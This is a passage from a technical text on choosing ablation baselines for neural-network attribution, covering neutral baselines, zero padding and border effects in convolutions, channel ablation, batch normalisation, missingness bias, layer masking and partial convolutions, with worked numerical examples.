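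The reply holds when something other than the encoding fixes the zero. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs exactly 0 whenever its weighted sum isn't positive, so the next layer receives zeros in ordinary use. Each one means that the unit is inactive. We also can't shift this zero by adjusting biases, although we could with h above. If two inputs give a ReLU unit sums of −1 and 2, its outputs are 0 and 2. Raising its bias by 1 changes them to 0 and 3, and no correction to the next layer's bias can restore the original difference of 2.

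Padding fixes the position of zero in a similar way. Convolutional layers often surround an image with a border of zeros so that the filter can also be centred on pixels at the edge. For example, suppose a filter with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 is applied to the inputs 3, 5 and 4. With one zero of padding on the left, the first output is 1 + 2·0 − 1·3 = −2. If we subtract 3 from each input and raise the bias to 4 to compensate, the outputs away from the border stay the same, but the first becomes 4 + 2·0 − 1·0 = 4. It returns to −2 only if the padding also changes from 0 to −3. Shifting the inputs of a zero-padded network therefore changes its function even when the bias is corrected, and zero, as the padding value, has a role that other values lack.

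Zero has a natural meaning outside the network for quantities such as the dose of a drug or the number of previous loans, but it may still be the wrong baseline. Izzo and colleagues give the example of features coded 1 if something is present and 0 if it is absent. A baseline of zeros always gives an absent feature a score of 0, even if its absence decided the outcome. If a lending model adds 5 points for having a guarantor, an applicant without one scores 0 on this feature. If the bank had instead coded "no guarantor" as 1, the weight would be −5, the bias would be 5 higher and the same applicant would score −5. Having no guarantor is a real state in both versions, but only the second compares the applicant with somebody who has one.

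### Neutral for the sum and neutral for the prediction

Zero is neutral for addition, but researchers also call an input neutral for the prediction when the output favours neither decision, as with a probability of 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. An input can be neutral in one sense but not the other. For example, Cui and Fan note that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image.

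Suppose a bank approves an application when y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ is above 10. If both inputs are zero, neither adds anything to the output, but the output is 1 and the bank clearly refuses. The decision is neutral when the output is exactly 10. This requires 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 9, which has infinitely many solutions, including x₁ = 3 with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 4.5 with x₂ = 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call a point on such a decision boundary the ideal baseline, though they use an average instead.

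Izzo and colleagues propose choosing among the solutions by setting every input with a positive weight to the same percentile of its own distribution, and every input with a negative weight to the opposite percentile. If the inputs with positive weights are at the 80th percentile, an input with a weight of −3 is at the 20th. Raising the percentile for positive weights can then only raise the output, so a search upward from the lowest percentile will find a point where the output reaches the threshold. They call these candidates "fair" because each input is equally far along its own range in the direction that raises the output.

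For the bank, suppose x₁ is spread evenly from 2 to 4 and x₂ from −1 to 1. With both inputs at percentile p, written as a fraction, the output is 1 + 2(2 + 2p) + 3(−1 + 2p) = 2 + 10p. The output reaches 10 at the 80th percentile, where x₁ is 3.6 and x₂ is 0.6. The table compares this baseline with the earlier ones for the applicant with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1.

| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
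|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Averages (3, 0) | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Threshold (3.6, 0.6) | 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

The total of 2 in the last row is the margin by which the bank approved the application, which is useful to anyone asking why it was approved. All three baselines are kernel-consistent, but only zero matches structural deletion.

A network with hidden layers is harder, because one input may raise some hidden units and lower others. Izzo and colleagues therefore work backwards, starting with the values of the last hidden layer that bring the output to the threshold. Each value becomes the target for one hidden unit, and they repeat the search on the layer before it. A unit that feeds several others may need a different target for each, so they make a copy of it for each one. Two hidden layers of 10 units need 100 baselines, and a third layer would need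 1,000. Each copy in the first hidden layer receives its own version of the baseline, so the replacement may not match any single input the original network could receive.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features, and on records of credit-card defaults with 23 features. They compared the neutral baseline with zeros, averages, random draws from the data and the observation farthest from the one under study. In one test, they removed features and measured how confident the model remained in either answer. Only the neutral baseline brought confidence steadily down to zero on all the data, which is unsurprising because it was chosen to give a probability of 0.5. In another test, they replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, then retrained the model to see how far its performance fell. Random draws did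 best on the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. They conclude that random draws and the neutral baseline rank features about equally well. The main reason to prefer the neutral baseline is therefore what its scores add up to.

Hentschel (2026) objects in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that a single constructed point may lie far from any real data. Such a point also has no obvious counterpart when there are more than two classes, because one percentile cannot satisfy several conditions at once. Hentschel instead averages over real inputs whose predictions are close to a neutral level, normally the model's average prediction, although a decision threshold can replace it. The procedure collects a fixed number of observations with nearby predictions, then slides this group up or down until its average prediction is as close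 as possible to the neutral level.

Hentschel gives the example of the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both inputs average 0. Because of the square, its average output is 2 but its output at the average input is only 1, so a baseline of averages is not neutral here. Using a single constructed point with an output of 2 as the baseline gave average scores of 1.68 for x₁ and −1.62 for x₂, while using 101 real observations with outputs near 2 gave 0.62 and −0.56. The constructed point's scores are large and nearly cancel because its position is unusual.

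For a linear child, the output at the average input equals the average output, so the average is neutral in Hentschel's usual sense. If the parents also follow a joint normal distribution, the observations with that output have the same averages as the whole dataset, and the method gives the same scores as mean ablation. The method has advantages over mean ablation only when the model is non-linear or the data are lopsided.

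In a second example, with a network that classified small images of digits, Hentschel measured how far each reference was from the average prediction. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for the 100 selected ones. Because the selection procedure minimises this distance, the result confirms that the procedure works but not that it gives better explanations. A drawback of random selection was that explanations based on different sets of 100 images shared only about 92% of their ten most important pixels.

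### Checking a score by re-encoding

To test whether a score depends on the encoding, a researcher can add a constant m to every value of one parent, subtract Wᵢm from the child's bias and confirm that the output is unchanged. For a convolution over a single-channel image, the amount to subtract is m times the sum of the filter's weights. If the outputs differ, something else in the network, such as padding, depends on where zero is.

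If the outputs match, the researcher computes the score again with the original procedure. A score from zero ablation will have moved by Wᵢm, so the researcher needs a reason to use that particular zero, such as an inactive unit or a connection that someone plans to prune. A score from mean ablation stays the same because the average moves with the data, as do the percentiles of Izzo and colleagues and the real observations of Hentschel. A different shift for each input is also worth trying, because the black-image baseline of Kindermans and colleagues passed with a constant shift but failed with a checkerboard.

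A baseline can pass the check without being appropriate. For example, replacing every input with its highest recorded value would pass, but few people would call that removal. The raw gradient also passes, but it is 2 for x₁ whether x₁ is 4 or 400, so it measures the child's sensitivity to the parent rather than the parent's contribution.

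## Removing pixels, patches and channels from a convolution

One input to a convolution usually feeds several outputs, and the outputs form a new image for the next layer. A pixel's score is therefore a small pattern of numbers rather than a single number, and setting the pixel to zero can leave a visible mark in the new image.

### The convolution as a matrix

Take a filter with weights −1 and 1 and no bias. Each output is the difference between two neighbouring inputs, so the filter detects changes in brightness. It fits on five inputs in four positions, which gives this matrix:

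| Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each row shows the parents of one output, and each column shows the outputs that one input reaches. The third input reaches y₂ with weight 1 and y₃ with weight −1. The first and last inputs each reach only one output.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, work out these counts for filters of any odd length. With a filter of length three and no padding, the first input reaches one output, the second reaches two and those in the middle reach three. One zero of padding at each end raises the first input's count to two, and two zeros raise it to three, the same as everywhere else. The gap is wider in two dimensions. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, report that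 under a 3×3 filter an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs, but a corner pixel to only one without padding and four with a one-pixel border. They add that these differences grow exponentially over the layers, so a corner pixel has far fewer routes to the final output than an identical pixel in the middle.

Wrap-around padding removes the difference by having the filter read values from the left end of the image when it runs off the right end. The matrix above would gain a fifth row, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, so every column would contain both weights. *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021) uses this kind of padding because the resulting matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous one shifted by one place.

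A researcher also has to decide what counts as the parent. Removing a pixel from a colour image means setting all three of its colour values to zero. A patch is a group of neighbouring pixels. A channel is a whole array, such as the red values of every pixel or, deeper in the network, all the outputs of one filter. Because the layer adds up its terms, the score of a patch or a channel is the sum of the scores of the numbers in it.

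### An edge that the original lacked

Suppose the five inputs are 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, as in an image of a plain wall. The filter outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. If we set the third input to zero, the output becomes 0, −5, 5, 0. Subtracting this from the original output gives the third input a score of 0, 5, −5, 0. These are its terms in the four sums, 1·5 in the second and −1·5 in the third.

The score is correct, but the output without the pixel contains a strong edge on either side of the gap, because the third input's terms no longer cancel those of its neighbours. The next layer therefore receives the same signal as it would from a wall with a black line painted on it.

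Now suppose that the third input is an object with a brightness of 9 in front of the wall.

| Case | Input | Output | Score of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is present | 5, 5, 9, 5, 5 | 0, 4, −4, 0 | |
| The layer drops its terms | 5, 5, 0, 5, 5 | 0, −5, 5, 0 | 0, 9, −9, 0 |
| The scene lacks the object | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, −4, 0 |

Zero ablation gives only the score of 9, which is what the pixel added to the second sum. The score of 4 is how much the output would change if somebody took the object away.

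To find the second, we need to know or guess what is behind the object. Copying the 5 from the neighbouring pixels makes the replacement depend on the other parents, so the score isn't kernel-consistent. With a fixed security camera, we could avoid this dependence by storing one image of the empty scene and using it as the baseline for every later frame.

The same effect appears in full-sized networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a central square to zero at every layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They found unusually high values along the top edge of the square in an early layer, and suggest that the abrupt change from image to zeros triggers edge-sensitive filters.

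With a larger patch, the artefact stays at the boundary. Setting the second and third inputs of the plain wall to zero gives outputs of −5, 0, 5, 0, and the output between the two zeroed inputs is still 0. For this filter, a large uniform patch therefore scores 0 everywhere except along its boundary, even though every pixel inside it contributes terms of 5 and −5.

Those terms can also cancel when a pixel's scores are added up over all four outputs. The third input of the plain wall gets 5 − 5 = 0 and appears to have no effect, while adding up absolute values gives 10. Neither total shows whether the pixel matters to the final prediction, because that depends on how later layers combine the outputs.

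### When other constants are neutral

The filter with weights −1 and 1 gives 0 for any uniform image, whether its pixels are all 5, all 7 or all 0. In general, if every input under a filter has the value c, the output is the bias plus c times the sum of the weights. When the weights add up to zero, a uniform image lies in the filter's null space, so replacing the whole input with any constant has the same effect as replacing it with zeros.

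Many edge detectors have this property. The traditional Prewitt, Sobel and Laplacian filters shown in *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) each have weights that add up to zero. By contrast, a smoothing filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ has weights that add up to 1. It leaves a constant image, such as one of all 7s, unchanged, so zero is the only constant that is neutral for it.

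Even for an edge detector, a nonzero constant is neutral only if it fills the whole window. Replacing only the third input of the wall with 7 gives 0, 2, −2, 0, whereas dropping that input's terms gives 0, −5, 5, 0.

Padding creates another exception. If we put a zero at each end of 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, the output is 7, 0, 0, 0, 0, −7. For a constant image like this one, the two border outputs are 0 only if every pixel is 0.

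In two dimensions, the result can differ between borders. The Sobel filter for vertical edges has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Along the top of the image, the filter's first row lies over the padding and the remaining weights still add up to zero, so every constant is neutral there. Along the left side, the filter's first column lies over the padding and the remaining weights add up to 4, so an image of 7s gives 28. Zero is the only constant that is neutral along all four sides.

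But an all-zero image may stop being neutral after the first layer. If that layer has a bias of 2, it turns the zeros into 2s. The next layer pads the 2s with 0s, which creates an edge at the border. Alsallakh and colleagues observed this when they gave an all-zero image to a network that detects traffic lights. The first layer's average output was uniform, but the second layer's differed along a border one pixel wide. This border grew thicker in later layers, and by the eighth it had started to spread inwards.

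### Removing a whole channel

Most convolutions read several channels at once. The filter has a separate slice of weights for each channel, and the layer adds up the results:

y[t] = b + Σ_c Σ_j F_c[j] · x_c[t + j]

Here t is the position of the output, c runs over the channels, j runs over the positions in the filter, and F_c is the filter's slice for channel c. Zeroing a channel and deleting its slice both make the same products zero, so they give the same output at every position, including the border, because the padding of a zeroed channel is also zero.

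A single pixel has no weights of its own in the filter. Deleting the weight 1 from the filter (−1, 1) would remove a term from all four outputs, although the third input reaches only one of them through that weight. We could instead delete the third column of the matrix, but the result would not be a convolution, since its rows would no longer share the same weights.

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) remove a channel by setting its outgoing weights to zero. They hold all other weights fixed and measure the effect as the new class score minus the original, so a negative effect means that the channel supported the class. They also tried shrinking the weights by different amounts instead of deleting them, and between 98% and 100% of the important channels and units they identified appeared in every run. This agreement is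 guaranteed for the next layer's sums, because multiplying a weight by 0.3 removes 70% of the term that deleting it would remove, but it is an experimental finding for class scores, which are computed several non-linear layers later.

The equivalence also provides a way to check an ablation tool:

1. Set the channel to zero at the input of the convolution, run the network and save the output.
2. Restore the channel, set its slice of weights to zero and run the network again.
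3. Compare the two outputs, which should agree except for rounding errors.

A mismatch can occur because the tool put the zeros in too early. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) notes that most activation functions leave a channel of zeros unchanged, but that a step with its own bias may not. If such a step adds 2 after the ablation, the convolution receives 2s. A mismatch can also occur because the channel feeds more than one layer, as in networks with skip connections. Zeroing the channel removes it from every layer it feeds, whereas deleting one slice removes it from only one.

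Pruning a network raises a similar problem. Setting the weights that produce a channel to zero does not necessarily make the channel zero, because its bias remains. *Simplify*, a Python library for shrinking pruned networks, therefore passes that bias on to the next layer before removing the channel.

*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses the same step to make mean ablation permanent. It selects units that vary little, replaces each with its average, and adds the average times the outgoing weight to the bias of the next linear layer.

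*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) points out that moving an average into the bias is only approximate in a convolution with zero padding. Suppose a channel always has the value 4 and its slice has the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. The channel adds 4 to each interior output but only 3 to an output at the border, where one weight falls on the padding. Raising the bias by 4 is therefore wrong by 1 at the border, an error that zeroing the channel avoids.

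### Batch normalisation

In many networks, a step called batch normalisation follows the convolution. It rescales each output channel using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training. *ResRep* (2020), a pruning method, gives the formula, which for one output is

z = (y − μ) · γ/σ + β

During training, the software calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. Afterwards, it normally uses fixed values saved during training.

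If the normalisation uses fixed values, μ and β cancel when we subtract one output from the other, so a parent's score is its term multiplied by γ/σ. The convolution and the normalisation together form a single linear layer, so setting the parent to zero still has the same effect as deleting its weights.

Recalculated values can give a very different result. In one example using the earlier child y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂, a batch contains only two cases, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The original outputs have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5. Without x₁, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.

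| Case | y | y without x₁ | z | z without x₁, fixed values | z without x₁, recalculated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1 | 12 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |

With fixed values, x₁'s score is its term divided by 5, which gives 8/5 = 1.6 in the first case and 4/5 = 0.8 in the second. With recalculated values, its score is 0 in both.

A batch of two is an extreme example, because any two different outputs become 1 and −1. But in a batch of any size, subtracting the new mean removes any constant the ablation left in every output, so replacing x₁ with zero, its average or any other constant throughout the batch gives the same result.

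Recalculating μ and σ also changes the child's kernel, so the score is not kernel-consistent. The score also depends on which other images are in the batch. A researcher should therefore switch the network to its saved values before ablating. Some other kinds of normalisation, such as layer normalisation, calculate their statistics separately for each input and have no saved values.

### Padding as a familiar zero

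Zero padding is a form of zero ablation that happens in ordinary use. When a filter overhangs the edge of an image, the layer drops the terms for the missing pixels. A network with zero padding is therefore trained with zeros next to image content. This makes zero a more familiar stand-in for missing content than most other constants, but in training these zeros appear only along the border, so they also carry information about position.

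Kayhan and van Gemert show this with a network that has one 5×5 filter, a ReLU and a final step that keeps the largest output. It learned to distinguish perfectly between a patch at the top left of a black image and one at the bottom right. A one-dimensional example shows how. With a zero of padding at each end, the filter (1, 0, 0) copies each input one place to the right. A bright first pixel appears in the second output, but a bright last pixel would land beyond the end, so its score is 0 however bright it is.

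In a larger network, this information can travel far. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions when Kayhan and van Gemert added a black border 128 pixels wide, while no pixel in a standard 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested whether ordinary image classifiers contain position information. The researchers kept each classifier fixed and trained a small module to predict horizontal position from the classifier's internal values. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the module received the photographs directly. For both classifiers, the correlation was even higher on plain white images, which contain no clues to position.

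In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the weights had been trained with padding. The researchers also trained a smaller network from scratch with each kind of padding and with none. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with wrap-around padding, 0.22 with copies of the nearest pixel, 0.21 with mirrored pixels and 0.20 with no padding.

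Some filters appear to specialise in detecting the border. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for filters whose outputs along the border differed even from their most extreme outputs elsewhere. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2% of the filters they examined. When they gave the 81 filters in ResNet-50 mirrored padding instead of zeros, the network's overall confidence in 37 classes changed by more than 7%. But only 67 of the 5,000 most affected images received a different label.

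Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a row or column of zeros anywhere in the input will activate these filters. If so, some of the effect of zeroing a rectangle could come from filters that respond to the rectangle as a border. But they found no such filters in the first layer of any of the three networks, so the warning applies more directly to zeroing part of a hidden layer than to blanking pixels in the image.

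There is also evidence that networks can learn to treat zeros as empty space. Islam, Kowal and colleagues pasted small photographs onto large plain backgrounds and trained a separate network for each background colour. Without padding, the networks classified 79% of the photographs correctly on the largest black background, where every value was 0, compared with 49% on a background of the dataset's average colour and 25% on white. With zero padding, accuracy was about 80% or higher on all three.

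A network can learn to work with zeros even when they are a poor guess at the missing content. Niemitalo, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, compared kinds of padding in a network that sharpens satellite images. Zero had up to 40 times the error of copying the nearest value when used to estimate the values just outside a hidden layer's border. Yet copying the nearest value reduced the error of the finished images by less than 1%, and it was slightly worse than zero in the outermost strip. They suggest that zeros mark the edge more clearly, so the network can use some of its capacity to compensate.

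The compensation seems to depend on training. When Niemitalo and colleagues left the outer strips out of the training objective, the error there became up to ten times as large with zeros as with copied values. A zeroed patch in the middle of an image is a similar case, because ordinary training doesn't reward compensating for it.

Padding can also make a network miss real objects. The traffic-light detector that Alsallakh and colleagues studied gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when it lay in a band affected by padding. Moving the image up or down made the light detectable again, and mirrored padding removed the blind spot. If a researcher had ablated the light inside that band, its attribution score could have been close to zero. That score would have been accurate for this network, but it would have reflected the light's position rather than its appearance.

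Part of the problem is that padding can be uneven. Suppose a filter of length three moves two places at a time over four inputs with a zero at each end. It fits in two positions and misses the zero on the right. With five inputs, it fits in three positions and reaches both zeros. For the same reason, common networks for 224×224 images use their padding only at the top and left when they reduce the image's size. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks on 225×225 images that contained no extra information, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

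Border effects can mislead an analysis even when the network works as intended. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined a network that models brain activity and found a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. These units were padding artefacts, and restricting the analysis to units from the centre of each channel removed them. The main analysis still includes them because they are part of how the network normally operates.

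When more of the scene is available, a researcher can measure how much of a patch's score comes from the padding by scoring the patch once with its real surroundings and once with zeros. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite images, describes surrounding each tile with real neighbouring pixels and then cropping the output to the original area.

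## How image networks respond to blanked regions

Setting a pixel to zero removes its terms from the first layer's sums, but every later layer still processes features computed from the altered image. The blanked region has edges that were not in the original photograph, for example when it covers part of a plain wall, and a deep network may respond to these edges as strongly as to anything in the photograph.

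In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied systematic shifts in a network's predictions caused by how a researcher blanks out part of an input, rather than by the loss of what was there. They call this missingness bias. For example, when they blacked out scattered patches of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle.

### Black patches and dropped patches

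Their main experiment compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Both had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, which also records the patch's position. Its later layers pass information between tokens and accept any number of them, so a researcher can drop a token without replacing it. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the researcher has to fill the removed region with something.

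Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 images into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They removed the patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using a standard ResNet-50 to judge salience. For ResNet-50 they blacked patches out, and for ViT-S they dropped the tokens. They then measured three things:

- Class entropy, which is high when the predictions spread evenly over the classes and zero when every image gets the same label.
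- The share of images whose predicted class stayed the same.
- How closely a changed prediction was related to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

A changed prediction alone doesn't prove bias, since a network should change its answer if the object is gone. The other measures, and removing the least salient patches first, help to distinguish bias from the loss of the object.

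When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the image. ViT-S still spread its predictions evenly across classes and often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

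Because this comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens worked better than blacking out patches.

Filling the blanked regions with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel biased ResNet-50 about as much as filling them with black. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise completely blurred images. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones.

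Jain and colleagues also ran a test on a second dataset that was closer to how people use ablation in practice. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. ViT-S was more consistent than ResNet-50. A researcher who covers people with black patches could therefore conclude that a network relies on people to recognise a bicycle, for example, when it had only reacted to a black shape beside the bicycle.

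### What happens to LIME explanations

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, scores the regions of an image by blanking many of them at once. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions and make many copies, with a random set of regions blanked out in each.
2. Run the network on every copy and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this output from which regions were present.
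4. Use each region's weight in the linear model as its score.

If each region is equally likely to be present or absent, about half of a typical copy is blank. LIME therefore relies on the kind of image that ResNet-50 handled badly.

Jain and colleagues made 1,000 copies of each image and repeated the procedure with eight fill colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the highest-scoring regions overlapped. For ResNet-50, the overlap was only slightly greater than for random explanations. ViT-S with dropped tokens had no fill colour to vary, so its explanations were perfectly consistent by design, which isn't evidence that they are right.

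In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and checked how quickly the prediction changed. ResNet-50's own LIME explanations did no better than random ones, because black patches changed the prediction wherever they fell. ViT-S's own explanations clearly did best, ahead of those from an identical network trained from a different random start.

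### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for a way to give convolutional networks something like dropped tokens. In their method, layer masking, a mask records which positions are present (1) and which are missing (0), and it travels through the network with the image. At each convolution, the method goes through these steps:

1. Set every missing position to zero.
2. Fill the missing positions next to the hole's edge with the average of their present neighbours. Repeat this inwards until the filled border is at least as wide as the filter.
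3. Apply the convolution with its usual weights.
4. Make a new mask, in which an output counts as present if at least one input under the filter was present.

Suppose the inputs are 5, 5, ?, ?, ?, 9, 9 and the filter has weights −1 and 1. The first round of filling puts a 5 on the left of the hole and a 9 on the right. The second puts their average, 7, in the middle. The filter then turns 5, 5, 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0. The two 2s come entirely from filled positions, so the new mask marks them as missing and the next layer discards them. Filling the hole with zeros would have produced 0, −5, 0, 0, 9, 0, which has a strong edge on each side of the hole.

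The hole is three positions wide before the layer and two wide after it. Outputs whose inputs straddle the hole's edge count as present, because discarding them would make the hole grow at every layer until little of the image remained. Many networks average each channel over all positions near the end. Layer masking divides this average by the share of positions present, so that a large hole doesn't shrink the result.

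Balasubramanian and Feizi compared this with black and grey fills on ResNet-50. The table shows the network's ImageNet accuracy with 16×16-pixel patches masked, averaged over masking levels from an intact image to a fully masked one.

| Treatment of missing patches | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
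| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With layer masking, accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half the patches missing at random. With black or grey patches, removing random patches reduced accuracy more than removing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered patches looking like a maze, whereas the salient ones tend to lie together. Under layer masking, removing the salient patches first reduced accuracy more, as one would expect if the content of the missing patches mattered more than the pattern they formed.

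The grey used to blank patches is the average ImageNet colour. ImageNet classifiers usually subtract this colour from their inputs, so grey patches normally enter the first convolution as zeros. This removes exactly the blanked pixels' terms from the first layer, yet the network's accuracy still collapses.

Keeping the blanked region at zero in every layer doesn't solve this either. Layer masking with zeros instead of neighbouring values had an average accuracy of 0.45 over all the masking patterns tested, barely above the 0.44 for grey patches. Filling from the neighbours raised it to 0.56.

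A mask's shape can also reveal the object it hides. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses along their outline, for example, leaves a black shape like a pair of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared masks that fitted the object with the same masks cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners. Of the masking methods tested, layer masking gave ResNet-50 the lowest average accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, which suggests that the network relied least on mask shape under this method. Mask colour can also mislead the network, which often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the masks were black.

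Layer masking also improved LIME explanations. When the researchers removed the 20 patches LIME ranked highest, ResNet-50 still classified 70% of images correctly if LIME had used black patches, 61% if it had used grey and 33% if it had used layer masking. A lower figure means that LIME had found patches the network needed. The researchers removed patches by greying them out in all three cases, so the test was also open to missingness bias. They also found that layer masking produced scores that matched the object's outline more closely, but this is weaker evidence because a network may be using the background.

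Layer masking loses its advantage on some networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a second ResNet-50 whose training images often had grey patches. When random patches were removed, its average accuracy was 0.723 with grey fill, 0.651 with black fill and 0.605 with layer masking. Grey fill also did better than layer masking on EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose training had included similar images.

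### Partial convolution

An older repair leaves the hole empty and scales up the result. It comes from *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018), on networks that fill in missing parts of photographs. Such networks used to start with a constant colour in the hole, which often left visible edges or colour mismatches in the finished picture. A partial convolution computes

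y = b + (n/k) · (sum of the terms for the inputs that are present)

where n is the number of positions under the filter and k is the number present. If none is present, the output is 0. As in layer masking, an output counts as present for the next layer if at least one of its inputs was.

A filter that averages three inputs with values 6, 6 and 6 outputs 6. If the middle input is missing and is replaced with zero, the output falls to (6 + 0 + 6)/3 = 4, as if the image were darker there. A partial convolution multiplies this 4 by 3/2, because only two of the three inputs are present, and gets 6.

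However, the factor depends on the number of inputs and not their weights, so it doesn't restore the right value for every filter. With weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the same inputs give 3 after zeroing and 4.5 after rescaling, although the complete window gives 6. For a filter that detects edges, rescaling increases the error. The table compares the treatments for the averaging filter and for the plain wall, with the wall's middle value missing.

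| Treatment of the middle value | Average of 6, 6, 6 | Filter (−1, 1) on 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Set to zero | 4 | 0, −5, 5, 0 |
| Partial convolution | 6 | 0, −10, 10, 0 |
| Filled from neighbours | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A network trained with partial convolutions, as the inpainting network was, can learn to handle the stronger edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi put partial convolutions into an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. Its average accuracy with random patches missing was 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.181 for black patches.

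Training made a similar difference at the borders of images. *Partial Convolution based Padding* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2018) treats the area beyond the border as a hole, so ordinary zero padding is the same method without the scaling factor. Over five training runs, ResNet-50 averaged 76.6% accuracy with rescaled borders and 76.1% with zero padding. Networks trained with zero padding lost a lot of accuracy when later given another kind of padding, while those trained with rescaling performed about the same with any kind.

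### Why the repairs change the kernel

Both repairs give the remaining inputs new weights. Suppose a filter has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the middle input is missing and there is no bias. Zeroing leaves w₁x₁ + w₃x₃, which is structural deletion. A partial convolution gives 1.5w₁x₁ + 1.5w₃x₃. Filling from the neighbours puts (x₁ + x₃)/2 in the middle, which gives

(w₁ + w₂/2)x₁ + (w₃ + w₂/2)x₃

When the middle input is removed from a kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, each remaining input has a weight of ¼ after zeroing, ⅜ after rescaling and ½ after neighbour filling. Rescaling and filling both change the remaining weights, so scores from either are not kernel-consistent. Describing filling as a change of replacement value doesn't make its scores consistent, because that value depends on the other inputs. Over a whole network, layer masking also discards some outputs and rescales the final average,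 so it changes the calculation however it is described.

A user may still want these scores because they measure something different. Suppose the averaging filter receives 6, 9 and 6. Its output is 7, and the middle input's term is 3. With that input missing, a partial convolution gives 6, so the score is 1. The 3 is what the connection adds to the sum, while the 1 is how far the pixel moved the average from that of its neighbours. For a whole photograph, people usually want to know what the network would have output based on the rest of the picture, which is closer to what the second number measures. Layer masking approximates that by estimating the missing values from nearby ones, much as conditional removal does with a full probability distribution.

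Dropping a token from a transformer has a similar effect. Attention layers average over tokens using weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have a weight of ⅓ each, dropping one can raise the others to ½. This rescaling is part of the layer's own rule, not a change to the kernel, but it still changes the other tokens' terms, so dropping a token isn't structural deletion.

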